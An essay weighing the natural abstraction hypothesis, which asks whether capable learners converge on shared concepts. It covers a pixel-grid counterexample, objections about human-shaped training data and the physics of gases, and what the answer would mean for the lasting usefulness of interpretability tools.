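*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are similar to each other. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that signals nearby flowers, while people needed years of study to work it out.

The essay's most developed example is a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels, which an agent can flip one at a time. If the agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, a short program for playing well will treat the two halves as categories. If it instead scores points for a white rim and a black central square, the program will use the rim and the centre. With unlimited memory, an agent could store what to do at each pixel and need no categories. So the goal and the memory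 limit determine which categories are useful, even when the sensors and environment are identical.

The game is a weaker counterexample than it appears. Its pixels start in a random configuration, and if their colours are independent, no part of the grid carries information about any other. The natural latent is then trivial, and the theory doesn't predict that agents will converge on the top half or the rim. As one commenter pointed out, these categories come from the scoring rules, not the grid. If both agents played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. The example does show that goals can create useful categories that the environment doesn't supply, and many human categories, such as furniture or weeds, may partly come from goals too.

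A defender of the hypothesis agreed with the essay that learners need similar environments, but argued that sufficiently capable learners don't need similar senses, since people can't see infrared light or radio waves but came to use both concepts. The defender also expected that learners wouldn't need similar goals, as long as their goals reward general-purpose ability, and said that a lack of convergence among capable systems with different goals would count strongly against the hypothesis.

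On this view, an environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker agents use different subsets of it. A system could avoid these abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but that would take enormous computation, and reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use them. The hypothesis is testable, since the prediction of a discrete set would fail if capable agents used a smooth continuum of slightly different concepts. But current networks provide limited evidence, because a defender can attribute almost any mismatch to insufficient capability unless someone specifies the required level in advance.

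### Data on a human scale

A further objection is that networks converge because of their training data. Photographs show things people find worth photographing, from positions where people stand, in wavelengths people see. Text describes the same world in human categories. A vision model and a language model may both have a concept of a car because people photograph and write about cars, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a learner with different data would find.

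Adding more kinds of data would help only partly. Satellite images and medical scans widen the range of data, but people still chose what to measure and built the instruments. A model trained only on simulations of quantum systems or on folding proteins might organise its inputs in ways that don't correspond to everyday objects. Physicists use different concepts at different scales, and the limits that connect their theories are often far from smooth. Combining data from every scale might therefore produce a patchwork rather than one set of concepts.

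Critics extend the argument to the gas, the favourite example of natural abstraction. To count the entropy of a classical gas, physicists must first divide its possible states into cells, and the laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be. Temperature also corresponds to different things in a gas of molecules and a gas of photons. The objection about temperature is weaker against natural latents. They require only that separate regions of a given system reveal the same value and be independent once that value is known, so the microscopic basis can differ between systems. The objection about cells is harder to answer, because someone has to choose how large the regions are and how precisely to measure them.

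The reason models agree on concepts affects how long interpretability tools are likely to stay useful. If the world forces capable learners towards the same concepts, tools that work on current models should keep working as training methods change. If the concepts come from human data, the tools may work very well on models trained on human text and pictures, but may work less well on systems trained mainly on simulations, scientific measurements or their own experience. Researchers could test this by training models on progressively less human data and recording when probes for familiar concepts start to need more labels or stop working.
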